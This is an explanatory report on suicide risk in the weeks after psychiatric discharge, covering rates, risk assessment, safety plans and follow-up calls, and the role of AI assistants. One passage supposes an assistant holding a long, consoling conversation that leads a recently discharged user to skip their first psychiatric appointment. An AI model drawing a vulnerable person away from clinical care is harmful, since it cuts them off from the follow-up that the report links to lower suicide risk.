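# What AI assistants should do in the weeks after a psychiatric crisis

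## What happens after a psychiatric crisis, and where assistants come in

A psychiatric crisis is an episode of acute mental distress, often with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, that leads or could lead to emergency or inpatient care. Clinicians call suicidal thoughts suicidal ideation, which ranges from a passive wish to be dead to a plan with intent. Discharge is the end of a hospital stay or emergency department visit, and researchers count the weeks of raised risk from that day.

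Hospitals are set up to treat the acute episode, but the danger outlasts it. In a report on care after suicidal crises, the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center (SPRC, 2022) warns that the risk "continues or is easily rekindled" in the days and weeks after discharge, and that people too often assume otherwise. Suicide rates in this period are far higher than in the general population. Many patients also lose continuity of care, meaning unbroken contact with the people treating them as they move from one setting to another. Meanwhile, a good number of people with suicidal thoughts have begun talking to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are available at any hour but are not part of the health system.

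### The route through a crisis

Health systems differ, but care in a crisis usually follows similar stages. Someone in distress, or a worried relative, may first contact a crisis line such as 988 in the United States, where a counsellor talks with them and can call for emergency help. Others go straight to an emergency department. Staff there treat any injury, ask about suicidal thoughts and plans, and decide whether the person can safely go home. If not, the person usually goes to a psychiatric ward, sometimes after a stay on a medical ward. Many people in crisis never reach a hospital.

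Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio provides most of these stages of care. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents With Suicidal Thoughts* (Thomas, Camacho and colleagues, 2024) describes a walk-in psychiatric emergency department, a 16-bed stabilisation unit for voluntary admissions, 38 inpatient psychiatric beds, and a consultation team for young people on the medical wards. The walk-in department handles about 8,000 visits a year, and the two psychiatric units together discharge a little over 2,000 patients, so most of those visits cannot have led to a psychiatric admission there.

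Where patients go next varies just as much. *Demographic, Socioeconomic, and Clinical Determinants of Repeat Suicide Attempts* covers 346 emergency visits for suicide attempts or self-harm at one community hospital. About a third led to admission there. Of the 227 that did not, 40% ended with a transfer to a psychiatric or addiction facility, 39% with a return home or to group housing, and 9% with a move to a correctional facility. Most of the admitted patients later went home too. Overall, about half of the visits were followed by a return home or to group housing, and further care for those patients depended on an outpatient service taking them on.

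What should happen next is fairly well agreed. The patient needs an early appointment. *Association between continuity of care and attendance of post-discharge follow-up* notes that in England, NICE, the national body for clinical guidance, recommends follow-up within seven days of leaving an inpatient unit. *Follow-Up After Hospitalization for Mental Illness (FUH)*, from the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which measures the quality of US health plans, explains that the clinician can use the visit to judge progress, deal with new symptoms and adjust the treatment. Many patients also go home with medication, and somebody has to renew the prescription and notice if they stop taking it. Patients should have a safety plan, a short written list, made with a clinician, of steps to take when suicidal thoughts return. They also need someone to call before the appointment, since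 the first week already carries a raised risk of suicide and readmission.

### Where contact breaks

Thomas and colleagues report that 42% of adolescents who attempt suicide miss their first scheduled appointment after leaving hospital, and that 25% never attend a session. They attribute these figures to "studies" but cite only one, a two-year follow-up of adolescents who had attempted suicide, which Burns, Cortell and Wagner published in 2008. One study is a narrow basis for a general claim about teenagers, and this one is rather old.

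The second number has independent support. Granboulan (2001), in *Predictive factors of post-discharge follow-up care among adolescent suicide attempters*, studied 167 patients aged 13 to 18 who were in hospital after an attempt. Three months later the researchers reached 92% of them by telephone. Of these, 25.5% had attended no follow-up, 11.1% had gone once, 31.4% had missed some appointments and 32.0% had kept them all. Attendance was better when staff had scheduled the appointment before discharge. The booking itself may have helped, or staff may find it easier to book for patients who already mean to come.

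Psychiatric patients miss up to 20% of their appointments, double the rate in other specialties, according to *Association between continuity of care and attendance of post-discharge follow-up*. If the 42% figure is right, adolescents who have recently attempted suicide miss their first appointment at about twice the general psychiatric rate.

Good figures for adults are harder to find. The closest are in NCQA's *Follow Up After Hospitalization for Mental Illness*, which reports the share of discharges after a stay for mental illness or self-harm that were followed by a visit with a mental health provider within 7 or 30 days. The measure doesn't separate patients who missed an appointment from those who never had one. These are the national averages for 2022.

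| Type of US health plan | Seen within 7 days | Seen within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial HMO | 48.4% | 70.1% |
| Commercial PPO | 46.5% | 68.8% |
| Medicaid HMO | 36.6% | 57.1% |
| Medicare HMO | 29.2% | 48.7% |
| Medicare PPO | 27.0% | 48.4% |

An HMO generally limits members to its own network of doctors, while a PPO gives them more choice. The Medicare rows come closest to an adult figure, because Medicare mainly covers people over 65 and some younger adults with disabilities, whereas the other plans include many children. About seven in ten Medicare discharges were not followed by a mental health visit within a week, and just over half were not followed by one within a month. There is little sign of improvement. The seven-day follow-up rate for Medicare HMOs was 38.1% in 2012, though NCQA warns that changes in the measure may distort comparisons over time.

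Cynthia Fontanella and colleagues followed 139,694 children and adolescents on Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes, after psychiatric hospital stays. Physician's Weekly reported that 56.5% had a follow-up visit within seven days, and that their risk of suicide over days 8 to 180 was 56% lower than among those who did not. The confidence interval is wide, from a 17% to a 77% reduction, and the visits were not randomly assigned. A family that can get a child to a clinic within a week may well protect the child in other ways. But the adolescents in Granboulan's study who kept their appointments had been more depressed and anxious at the time of the attempt, and had more often planned it. If that pattern holds elsewhere, patients who attend start out at higher risk, and a simple comparison would understate the value of the visit.

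Evidence from a trial is cleaner but less encouraging. The intervention in *An Emergency Department Intervention for Linking Pediatric Suicidal Patients* (2011) raised attendance at outpatient care to 92%, against 76% in the comparison group, but showed no clear clinical benefit. The trial was not designed to detect a difference in deaths, which are too rare for a study of that kind. The benefit of attending also presumably depends a good deal on what happens at the appointment.

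There is also a limit to what better follow-up could achieve. *Contact With Mental Health Services Prior to Suicide*, a meta-analysis of mostly Western European and North American studies, found that 18.3% of people who died by suicide had been in contact with inpatient mental health services in the year before, and only 25.7% with inpatient or outpatient services. The weeks after discharge are a time of concentrated risk for a fairly small group, but most people who die by suicide have not recently been discharged.

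### What a general-purpose assistant is

A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot that responds to typed or spoken requests on almost any subject. People use the same product to draft a cover letter, check a recipe and describe a bad night. Its developers, unlike those of apps sold for therapy, did not design it as a treatment. Depending on the product and its settings, it may have memory, which means it keeps information from earlier conversations to use in later ones.

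A nurse who telephones a patient three days after discharge can open the clinical record and see the diagnosis, the medication and the date of the next appointment. By default, an assistant has only what the user has told it and what its memory has kept. Unless the user mentions the hospital stay, the assistant has no direct evidence of it, and it cannot check whether the user attended the next appointment. The nurse also has a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care of the patient. Starting a chat with an assistant does not by default create that duty.

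No one else automatically hears about a worrying conversation. In May 2026, OpenAI added an optional ChatGPT feature called Trusted Contact, which can alert a person the user has nominated. But the user has to set it up beforehand, as the US public broadcaster NPR explained in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). Without a nominated contact, ChatGPT can only suggest that the user call a relative or a crisis line.

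### How many people talk to assistants about suicide

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

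Although the percentages are small, NPR estimated from the same data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT, which implies at least roughly 670 million weekly users. But OpenAI measured something narrower than "discuss". The 0.15% refers to explicit signs of planning or intent, so it probably leaves out many people who mention a passive wish to be dead or talk about a crisis they had last month.

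The estimate is also fragile because real cases are rare, a familiar problem in medical screening. If 15 of 10,000 users are expressing suicidal intent, a detector that catches all 15 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 100 people by mistake, more than six for every real case. (The 1% is an illustration, not OpenAI's error rate.) OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and that small changes in method can shift the totals considerably.

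In September 2026, NPR was still using figures from the October 2025 release. Survey research published since that release covers the wider habit of asking chatbots for mental health advice. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. According to RAND's summary, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% had used a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most of these users had told nobody.

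Estimates for adults are higher and vary more. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* collects estimates of 24% to 47% from general adult samples, and one of 49% from people with a past or present mental health condition. The spread is unsurprising given how much the surveys differ in their recruitment methods and questions.

None of this research looks separately at people who have just left hospital. Even the rate at which people would turn to a chatbot specifically for suicidal thoughts was unknown in August 2026, according to *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a study with 58 participants.

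### Staying in care or drifting out of it

*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, 2026) comes closest to showing how assistants and human care interact. The October 2025 survey covered 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49. They were recruited from a commercial panel, so the sample was not nationally representative. About 35% used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. Respondents who had thought about suicide in the past year had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, after adjustment for other characteristics. Among the 511 people who used AI for mental health support and had ever seen a mental health professional, 28.4% said they had seen professionals less often since they started using it.

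That last number doesn't prove that chatbots displace therapists, because it comes from a single survey that relies on people's own account of the change. Chatbots may be displacing therapists, but people also stop therapy because they feel better, run out of money or lose their insurance, and some of them may have turned to a chatbot afterwards to fill the gap. The survey does show that the two trends occur together in a sizeable minority, and that people with suicidal thoughts are over-represented among the heaviest users.

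Other people use an assistant alongside the human help they already have. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist whose organisation runs peer support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, told NPR that many members now occasionally use chatbots in addition to human support. These members have already found a group and kept going to it, so they may be unusually well placed to use a chatbot in this way. OpenAI tracks the opposite pattern, exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, as part of what it calls emotional reliance. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment.

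The question is when an assistant helps a person stay in care and when it pulls them away. OpenAI trains its models to point users to a crisis line, but that addresses only part of the question. Someone ten days out of hospital may be in no immediate danger but dread their first appointment on Thursday. On Wednesday night, they might use the assistant to work out what to tell the psychiatrist, or they might have a long, consoling conversation with it and decide that they no longer need to go. They could feel better after either conversation and give it the same good rating.

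## How high the risk is, and when it peaks

Researchers state suicide rates after discharge in deaths per 100,000 person-years, where a person-year is one person followed for one year. This lets them compare a study that followed patients for a week with one that followed them for a decade. It also produces very high rates for short periods, because it scales the deaths in a few high-risk days up to a full year.

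### Rates after discharge

The broadest estimate comes from a 2017 meta-analysis by Daniel Chung, Matthew Large and colleagues. According to NEJM Journal Watch, it pooled 100 studies from five continents, with almost 18,000 suicides in 4.7 million person-years. The overall suicide rate after discharge was 484 per 100,000 person-years, compared with a global rate of 11.4 per 100,000 in 2012, according to UNSW. The rate was 1,132 in studies of the first three months and still 277 in studies that followed patients for more than ten years. Patients admitted with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had more than four times the overall rate.

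The same group's *Meta-analysis of suicide rates in the first week and first month* (Chung, Hadzi-Pavlovic and colleagues, 2019) pooled 24 studies of the first week and 29 of the first month. It estimated 2,950 suicides per 100,000 person-years for the week (95% confidence interval 1,740 to 5,000) and 2,060 for the month (1,300 to 3,280). These two figures understate how fast the rate drops, because the month includes the week. In a draft that the journal released with the peer reviews, the researchers separated the two periods for 15 studies that had reported both. The rate was 3,170 in the first week and 1,060 in the rest of the month.

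That pattern is more certain than the rates themselves. Chung and colleagues found signs of publication bias towards high rates. According to the draft, the pooled first-week rate was 5,090 in the 16 studies with published figures and 1,400 in eight whose authors supplied unpublished ones. Rates also seem to vary by region. The first-month rate was 1,030 in North American studies and 3,230 in Asian ones, with wide margins of error around both. A typical hospital's rate could easily be half the pooled estimate.

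More recent US data also point to a lower suicide rate, well under half of Chung's estimate, though it falls just as steeply. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (2025) covers 197,581 veterans, of whom 561 died by suicide within 180 days of discharge. The first-week rate was between 891 and 1,195 per 100,000 person-years, depending on the part of the sample, and fell to between 112 and 141 after day 90.

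*Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* (Grossmann, Johansson and colleagues, 2025) followed 72,275 people in Sweden whom hospitals had treated against their will between 2010 and 2020. Their suicide rate was 2,941 in the first month, 1,321 over the first year and 738 over five years. These figures may be somewhat too high because they include deaths of uncertain intent, which made up about 23% of the total.

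The most detailed figures for the first days after discharge come from Finland. In *Variations in Suicide Risk and Risk Factors After Hospitalization for Depression*, Aaltonen, Sund and colleagues (2024) used national registers to follow every adult who left hospital after treatment for depression between 1996 and 2017, a total of 193,197 discharges among 91,161 people. In the first three days, the suicide rate was 6,062 per 100,000 person-years, about 330 times the rate in the general population. It was 8,551 for men and 4,359 for women. These rates are higher than the pooled ones partly because depression carries more risk after discharge than most other diagnoses. In the most recent third of the study period, the three-day rate was a little over half of what it had been in the late 1990s.

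These figures all describe people leaving psychiatric wards. Many people in crisis go home from an emergency department instead, and much less is known about their first weeks. *Meta-analysis of suicide rates among people discharged from non-psychiatric settings* (Wang, Swaraj and colleagues) pooled 115 studies of people who had come to an emergency department or general ward with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Their suicide rate after discharge was 483 per 100,000 person-years, almost the same as the long-run rate for psychiatric patients. Follow-up averaged about five years, which would hide any early peak, but there probably is one. *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge* (Berge, Fröding Saric and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of adults leaving a hospital emergency department in which suicides within 30 days were rare, but those that occurred were often in the first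 few days.

### From a rate to one person's chance

To turn a rate into a chance for one person, multiply it by the length of the period in years. For the Finnish patients' first three days:

6,062 / 100,000 × 3 / 365 ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000.

The raw count gives the same answer, since 96 people died in those days after 193,197 discharges. Chung's three-month rate works the same way: 1,132 / 100,000 × 1/4 ≈ 0.0028, or about 1 in 350. (The exact formula is 1 − e^(−rate × time), but at chances this small the difference is negligible.)

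Applied to each period in the Finnish study, the calculation gives the last column below.

| Time since discharge | Suicides | Rate per 100,000 person-years | Chance of suicide in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0–3 | 96 | 6,062 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Days 4–7 | 80 | 3,884 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Days 8–30 | 272 | 2,474 | 1 in 640 |
| Days 31–90 | 381 | 1,545 | 1 in 390 |
| Days 91–365 | 682 | 758 | 1 in 175 |
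| Second year | 465 | 478 | 1 in 210 |

The rate falls from row to row, but the chance of suicide within each period mostly rises because the later periods are much longer. A patient's chance of suicide is about 1 in 6,000 on an average day in the first three days, and about 1 in 76,000 on an average day in the second year. Only 9% of the suicides in the two years came in the first week, and about 23% came in the first month. The first week is by far the most dangerous, but a service that stopped contact at the end of it would miss most of the deaths.

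A suicide rate can be hundreds of times higher than normal while each person remains very likely to survive. Over any three days, someone in the general Finnish population has roughly a 1 in 660,000 chance of suicide. In the first three days after discharge from treatment for depression, the rate is 330 times as high, or about 1 in 2,000. It may help a patient or a frightened parent to know that 1,999 of 2,000 such patients survive those three days. A health service that discharges 2,000 such patients a year should expect about one suicide within three days, five within a month and ten within 90 days, if its patients resemble the Finnish ones.

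### Explanations for the peak

Risk after discharge must be high partly because of who gets admitted. Hospitals take people in at their worst, often because they are suicidal, so recently discharged patients were at extreme risk a short time ago. Grossmann and colleagues describe the later fall in risk as partly regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected at an extreme to be less extreme when measured again.

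The Finnish data fit this account. In the first three days, patients with severe depression died by suicide at about twice the rate of those with moderate depression, but by the second year there was no clear difference. For patients admitted after a suicide attempt, the rate started at 3.7 times that of other patients and fell to 1.8 times. The risk that came with the acute illness seems to have declined as the illness eased.

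*Meta-analysis of risk factors for suicide after psychiatric discharge* (Tai, Pincham and colleagues, 2025), which Large also co-wrote, had a less clear result. The researchers found 83 studies and tested whether the strongest risk factors, such as previous self-harm and suicidal ideation, were weaker in studies with longer follow-up. If acute illness drives the peak, its markers should matter less as time passes. The researchers found no such weakening and concluded that the peak and the decline "remain unexplained". Although it covers only depression, the Finnish study is probably the better test, because it tracks the same patients through successive periods, whereas Tai and colleagues had to compare studies that differed in many other ways.

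Selection also explains why the risk is so high better than it explains why it falls so fast. The Finnish rate dropped by more than a third between the first three days and the next four, and severe depression rarely lifts that quickly. Suicidal thoughts don't seem to fade that quickly either. For *Suicidal Ideation After Discharge From Psychiatric Hospital*, Ryberg, Diep and colleagues (2026) sent 36 patients in Norway a short phone survey five times a day for ten days after they left the hospital. The patients reported suicidal thoughts in 49% of completed surveys, and the average intensity did not change over the ten days. The group was small, and every patient had a safety plan and planned outpatient treatment, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that something about the move from ward to home adds to the danger.

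Patients describe the move from ward to home as a shock. *Experiences of Suicidality Following Discharge From a Mental Health Inpatient Unit* (Heapy, Haddock and colleagues, 2026) brought together 29 interview-based and similar studies from 11 countries, with more than 400 participants. People described feeling unprepared to leave the safety of the ward and return to everyday hardship, and many felt neglected by services once they were home. This is the most direct evidence that returning to the same stresses and losing round-the-clock support both matter. However, the people interviewed had all survived, and, as the researchers acknowledge, people can describe what was hard without knowing what made them suicidal.

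Evidence on lost support is mixed. *Follow-Up Timing After Discharge and Suicide Risk Among Patients Hospitalized* (Che, Gwon and Kim, 2023) found that, in a Korean cohort, earlier outpatient care was associated with a lower risk of suicide for every diagnosis examined except anxiety disorder. *Short-term Suicide Risk After Psychiatric Hospital Discharge* (Olfson, Wall and colleagues, 2016) found a 70% higher risk among US patients who had received no outpatient health care in the six months before admission, and so had no existing care to go back to. Neither study was randomised. In Finland, patients who lived alone had no higher a suicide rate than other patients in the first month, and perhaps a lower one. Their rate rose above that of other patients only after about three months.

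Hospitals may also discharge people too soon. In Alberta, Canada, 48.9% of 1,004 patients about to leave psychiatric units reported suicidal thoughts, according to *Suicidal ideation among mental health patients at hospital discharge*. The figure comes from one item of a depression questionnaire that covers the previous two weeks, so some patients may have been reporting how they felt when they arrived. In an older Finnish register study, *The characteristics of suicides within a week of discharge after psychiatric hospitalisation*, patients who died by suicide within a week of discharge had improved less in hospital and were functioning worse when they left than those who died by suicide later.

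Evidence on length of stay only weakly supports the same idea. Among Aaltonen's patients, the raw three-day rate was about the same after short and long stays. Once the researchers adjusted for severity and other differences, the rate was 44% lower after stays of more than three weeks than after stays of under a week. Studies of whole regions are also inconclusive. *Psychiatric inpatient bed capacity and suicide mortality in Sweden* (2026) describes the evidence on bed numbers and suicide as conflicting.

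Finally, admission itself could do harm, through stigma, the loss of a job or role, or the experience of coercion. Coercion is the easiest of these to check, and it doesn't look like the main cause of the early peak. Grossmann and colleagues found almost the same first-month rate in involuntary patients as in psychiatric inpatients generally (a ratio of 1.02), and a gap appeared only later. The comparison group included some involuntary patients, which would shrink a real difference but not eliminate it.

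Hospitalisation itself is harder to rule out as a cause. Berge and colleagues cite a Norwegian national cohort in which suicide risk was seven times higher in the four weeks after an admission for acute physical illness. *Risk of suicide after hospitalizations due to acute physical health conditions* (Asheim, Nilsen and colleagues, 2024) found that in the youngest age group the risk was 3.5 times higher even among those with no recent contact with a psychiatric hospital. Discharge from any hospital may be a dangerous time, or sudden serious illness may itself cause despair. For psychiatric patients, *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a 2026 review, leans towards severity of illness rather than hospitalisation as the explanation. That is probably right for the overall level of risk, but the abrupt change of circumstances could still explain some of the timing.

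### Why sorting patients by risk works badly

Many services label each patient high or low risk before discharge to try to identify those who need the most attention. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies that had combined several patient characteristics into such labels and then counted suicides. Of the patients who later died by suicide, 56% had been labelled high risk (the sensitivity). Of those who did not, 79% had been labelled lower risk (the specificity). Over an average of about five years, 5.5% of high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. Newer studies predicted suicide no better than older ones.

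Those figures are less impressive when applied to a rare event. Among 100,000 discharged patients, Chung's three-month rate implies about 283 suicides. This example assumes that the labels work as well over three months as over five years.

| Label at discharge | Patients | Suicides within three months | Chance for one patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 21,100 | 158 | 1 in 130 |
| Lower risk | 78,900 | 125 | 1 in 630 |

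More than 99% of the patients labelled high-risk survive the three months, so the label is a false alarm for nearly all of them. Yet 44% of the deaths occur among patients the service rated lower-risk. The same difficulty limits OpenAI's estimates of suicidal users, and better questions on the ward can only partly solve it.

Berge and colleagues reviewed the notes of all 140 adults in Sweden who died by suicide in 2015 within three months of psychiatric discharge. At the last recorded consultation before discharge, doctors had noted a raised suicide risk for 35 of them. The assessment was missing for another 30, so doctors had flagged about a third of the patients with a recorded assessment. The flagged patients did not die significantly sooner than the rest. A service that followed up only the flagged patients would have left out most of these people. Because everyone in the study died,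 it can't show whether the assessments distinguished patients who would die by suicide from those who would not.

The same factor can also predict lower risk at first and higher risk later, so a fixed checklist can mislead. In the Finnish cohort, patients with an alcohol use disorder had less than half the suicide rate of other patients in the first three days after discharge, but about one and a half times the rate from the second month on. Aaltonen and colleagues suggest that drinking had contributed to the crisis in some of these patients and that the admission served as detoxification.

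Time since discharge is a better guide than most of these characteristics, and establishing it takes no clinical judgement. In their draft, Chung and colleagues noted that the first-week rate is about six times the long-term rate among former inpatients, a larger difference than the one between high-risk and lower-risk patients in Large's meta-analysis. If a user mentions a recent discharge, that fact and the date are likely to be more useful to an assistant than any attempt to score the user's risk.

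Large and his co-authors conclude from this evidence that services should offer follow-up to everyone they discharge. Chung and colleagues call for more short-term follow-up and a safer transition to care in the community, and according to UNSW's account of the 2017 work, former inpatients should have access to care for years. Large has co-written most of the pooled estimates in this field, so support from other researchers matters. Berge's group, working separately and using Swedish records, also argues for prompt follow-up for all patients.

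### The case for assessing risk anyway

Some researchers still support sorting patients by risk. Grossmann and colleagues, for example, call identifying the people most at risk "an essential first step in directing resources and efforts". A high-risk label can be wrong about most of the people who receive it and still be useful for allocating scarce help. In the table above, the high-risk fifth of patients accounts for more than half of the deaths. If a service can make daily home visits to only one patient in five, visiting the high-risk group would reach nearly three times as many of the people who would otherwise die as choosing patients at random.

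High-risk labels may also predict suicide better than Large's 2016 figures imply. In a later meta-analysis by Tai and colleagues, patients in high-risk categories had 7.65 times the odds of suicide after discharge, compared with 4.84 in the earlier one. Tai and colleagues still describe risk factors as generally modest. That is fair for the individual factors, the strongest of which was previous self-harm (2.75), but it somewhat understates the strength of the combined category.

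A subtler problem with judging assessments by who dies is that clinicians act on them. Berge and colleagues point out that a doctor who sees imminent danger may delay the discharge or tighten safety measures, and if that works, the patient lives and the warning looks like a false alarm. Studies of routine care will therefore tend to underrate good clinical judgement, by an unknown amount.

Statistical models might predict risk better than clinicians because they can combine far more information. The 2025 veterans study trained a model on 287,243 discharges, using social circumstances and computer analysis of text, and tested it on 126,800 later ones. Only about 1 in 350 of those veterans died by suicide within 180 days, so even if a model picked out a group at ten times the average risk, about 97% of that group would survive the period. Their higher risk could be ample reason to offer them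 intensive support, but it would be a poor reason to detain them or to withhold a phone call from everyone else.

The two sides differ less in practice than their conclusions suggest. Grossmann and colleagues, who want better risk assessment, also suggest a mental health review after one week and a safety plan before discharge for everyone leaving involuntary care. The remaining disagreement is about expensive help, such as intensive home treatment, which no service can give to all its patients. A call or a message costs so little that the case for sorting people by risk first is weak.

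## Safety planning with follow-up calls

One form of follow-up that a service could offer nearly everyone is a safety plan combined with phone calls after discharge. US psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed the standard version of the plan. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has been introducing the combination in all 140 of its health care systems, according to *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population*.

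Safety plans have largely replaced the no-suicide contract, in which a patient promised not to act on suicidal thoughts and to seek help in a crisis. *Safety Planning*, an article about the day of discharge, reports no evidence that these contracts reduce suicidal behaviour. It also warns that patients may hide suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician. With a safety plan, the patient makes no promise, and the clinician and patient accept that the thoughts may return and decide in advance what the patient will do.

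The plan has to exist before an acute suicidal crisis because these crises are often very short, and a professional can rarely step in during one. *An Emergency Department Intervention and Follow-Up to Reduce Suicide Risk*, which reports interviews with 100 veterans who had received a plan and calls, gives this as the main rationale for the whole approach.

### The six steps

The clinician and patient start by talking through the recent crisis. In the pilot trial *Increasing Safety Plan Use and Reducing Suicidal Ideation Among Emerging Adults* (2026), clinicians also used a "suicide risk curve", which shows how suicidal urges rise, peak and subside. The clinician and patient then write the plan in the patient's own words, starting with things the patient can do alone, followed by friends, family and professionals to contact. Someone in immediate danger should contact the professionals first.

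The examples below are invented. The last column shows how many of the 100 veterans named each step as helpful. Each veteran could name more than one.

| Step | Example of an entry | What it is for | Named as helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning signs | "I stop answering messages" | Noticing a crisis early enough to act | 8% |
| 2. Coping alone | Walk the dog, play a favourite album | Getting through the first minutes without depending on anyone | 27% |
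| 3. People and places that distract | The corner café, a cousin who talks about football | Finding company without having to mention the thoughts | 52% |
| 4. People to ask for help | A sister who knows about the hospital stay | Telling someone what is happening | 47% |
| 5. Professionals | The clinic's number, a crisis line | Reaching trained help when the earlier steps are not enough | 45% |
| 6. A safer home | A relative looks after anything dangerous | Putting time and distance between an urge and an act | 1% |

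The veterans' answers show what they valued, which may differ from what protected them. The clearest example is making the home safer, which only six of the 100 remembered being in their plan, although good evidence supports limiting access to dangerous means. This step is taken before a crisis, so patients don't need to remember it during one. But if so few remember discussing it, many probably never did it.

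Of the 100 veterans, 88 could say where their plan was and 61 had used it to reduce their risk, most of them frequently or daily. Of the 18 who explained why they had not used it, five had relied on strategies that weren't in the plan and four had felt too distressed.

### What happens in a call

In the VA programme, a trained member of the project staff made the first call within seven days of the emergency department visit. The caller asked about the patient's mood, assessed suicide risk, and then checked whether the patient was following the treatment recommendations. If something was making it hard to attend an appointment, the caller and patient tried to solve the problem together. They also reviewed the safety plan and changed anything that no longer fitted.

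The calls continued weekly until the patient attended a first outpatient appointment. Within a week of that visit, the caller rang again to ask how it had gone and to deal with anything that might keep the patient from going back. A caller who detected raised or imminent risk contacted a lead investigator or the emergency services.

In the interviews, 83% of the veterans remembered the mood check, 33% remembered going over the plan and 21% remembered discussing appointments. When asked what had helped, 75% mentioned having someone check in regularly and 58% mentioned feeling cared for, but only 12% said the calls had reinforced their use of the plan. Almost all of them (99%) said they would recommend the programme to a friend in crisis, but they were volunteers who had completed it, so they were probably more satisfied than veterans in general. Their answers are more useful for showing which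 parts of the programme stood out.

### The Veterans Affairs study

In *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care*, Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) tested safety planning with follow-up calls in a study of 1,640 patients who had come to VA emergency departments in a suicidal crisis. Five departments provided the plan and calls, and four provided usual care. Over the next six months, 3.03% of patients who received the plan and calls engaged in suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.29% of those who received usual care, a relative reduction of 43%. Patients who received the plan and calls were also about twice as likely to attend at least one outpatient mental health visit, according to *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*.

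The number needed to treat is the number of patients who must receive an intervention for one fewer to have the bad outcome. It is 1 divided by the difference between the two risks:

1 / (0.0529 − 0.0303) = 1 / 0.0226 ≈ 44.

Among 44 patients in usual care, about 2.3 would engage in suicidal behaviour within six months, compared with about 1.3 among 44 patients given a safety plan and follow-up calls. If the intervention caused the difference, that is a large benefit from a brief session and a few phone calls.

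The study can't establish that safety planning with follow-up calls caused the result, because it didn't randomise patients. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*, a 2025 review, wrongly calls it a randomised trial. Patients' treatment depended on which hospital they went to, so any other difference between the hospitals could have contributed to the result. The five intervention sites may have had patients at lower risk, better outpatient clinics or different habits of recording suicidal behaviour. Statistical adjustment can correct only for measured differences.

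Veterans also had to agree to join the programme, and people who accept weekly calls may already be more willing to seek help. If the comparison patients faced no similar choice, the groups differed from the start. At the reported rates, fewer than 90 of the 1,640 patients engaged in suicidal behaviour, so a modest imbalance between hospitals could change the result substantially. A real benefit is still the most likely explanation, because other studies with different weaknesses also suggest one, but its size is uncertain.

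### ED-SAFE

One of those other studies, ED-SAFE, enrolled 1,376 adults at eight US emergency departments who had attempted suicide or had active suicidal thoughts in the previous week (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017, *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*). Each department began with usual care, then started to screen every patient for suicide risk. In the third and last phase, it added a second risk assessment by a physician, a safety plan that patients filled in on their own, and up to seven phone calls over a year. Callers could also speak to a partner or relative up to four times, and they sent a personal letter when they couldn't get through.

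| Phase | Patients | Attempted suicide within a year | Attempts per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 497 | 22.9% | 0.45 |
| Screening | 377 | 21.5% | 0.44 |
| Screening, plan and calls | 502 | 18.3% | 0.31 |

Screening alone made no significant difference. In the full programme, the share of patients who attempted suicide was about 5 percentage points lower than in usual care, a number needed to treat of 22. This number is half the VA figure, even though the relative reduction was only 20%. It is lower because attempts were far more common among ED-SAFE's patients, so the same relative reduction prevents more of them. ED-SAFE also followed patients for twice as long.

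The evidence for the reduction is borderline. A direct comparison of how long patients went without an attempt gave a p-value of 0.08, which fell to 0.03 after adjusting for differences between the groups. Something else that changed between 2010 and 2013 could also explain the reduction. This seems unlikely, because Miller and colleagues found no seasonal effect or trend within the phases, and national suicide rates held steady or rose. Five patients died by suicide, two in the usual-care phase and three in the full programme, which is far too few to show whether the programme affected deaths.

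Few departments could easily copy the programme. *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* describes it as resource-intensive and hard to sustain without research support. Nine of the programme's ten callers were psychologists or psychology fellows. This is one reason automating some of the work is attractive.

### Newer trials and pooled results

The strongest recent evidence comes from people leaving jail rather than hospital. *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) randomised 800 people who had recently attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with intent, and followed the 655 who were released. In the intervention group, a clinician from a community mental health centre made a safety plan with each person in jail, then aimed to call them at least four times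 over six months. The comparison group received standard care, with a year of monitoring and emergency referral.

The researchers counted suicide events, which included attempts, preparations for an attempt and hospital stays for suicidal crises. They estimated 311 events per 100 people per year in the comparison group and 182 in the intervention group, a 42% reduction. Attempts alone were 55% lower in the intervention group. Because people were randomly assigned to get the plan and calls, the result doesn't depend on comparing different hospitals or years.

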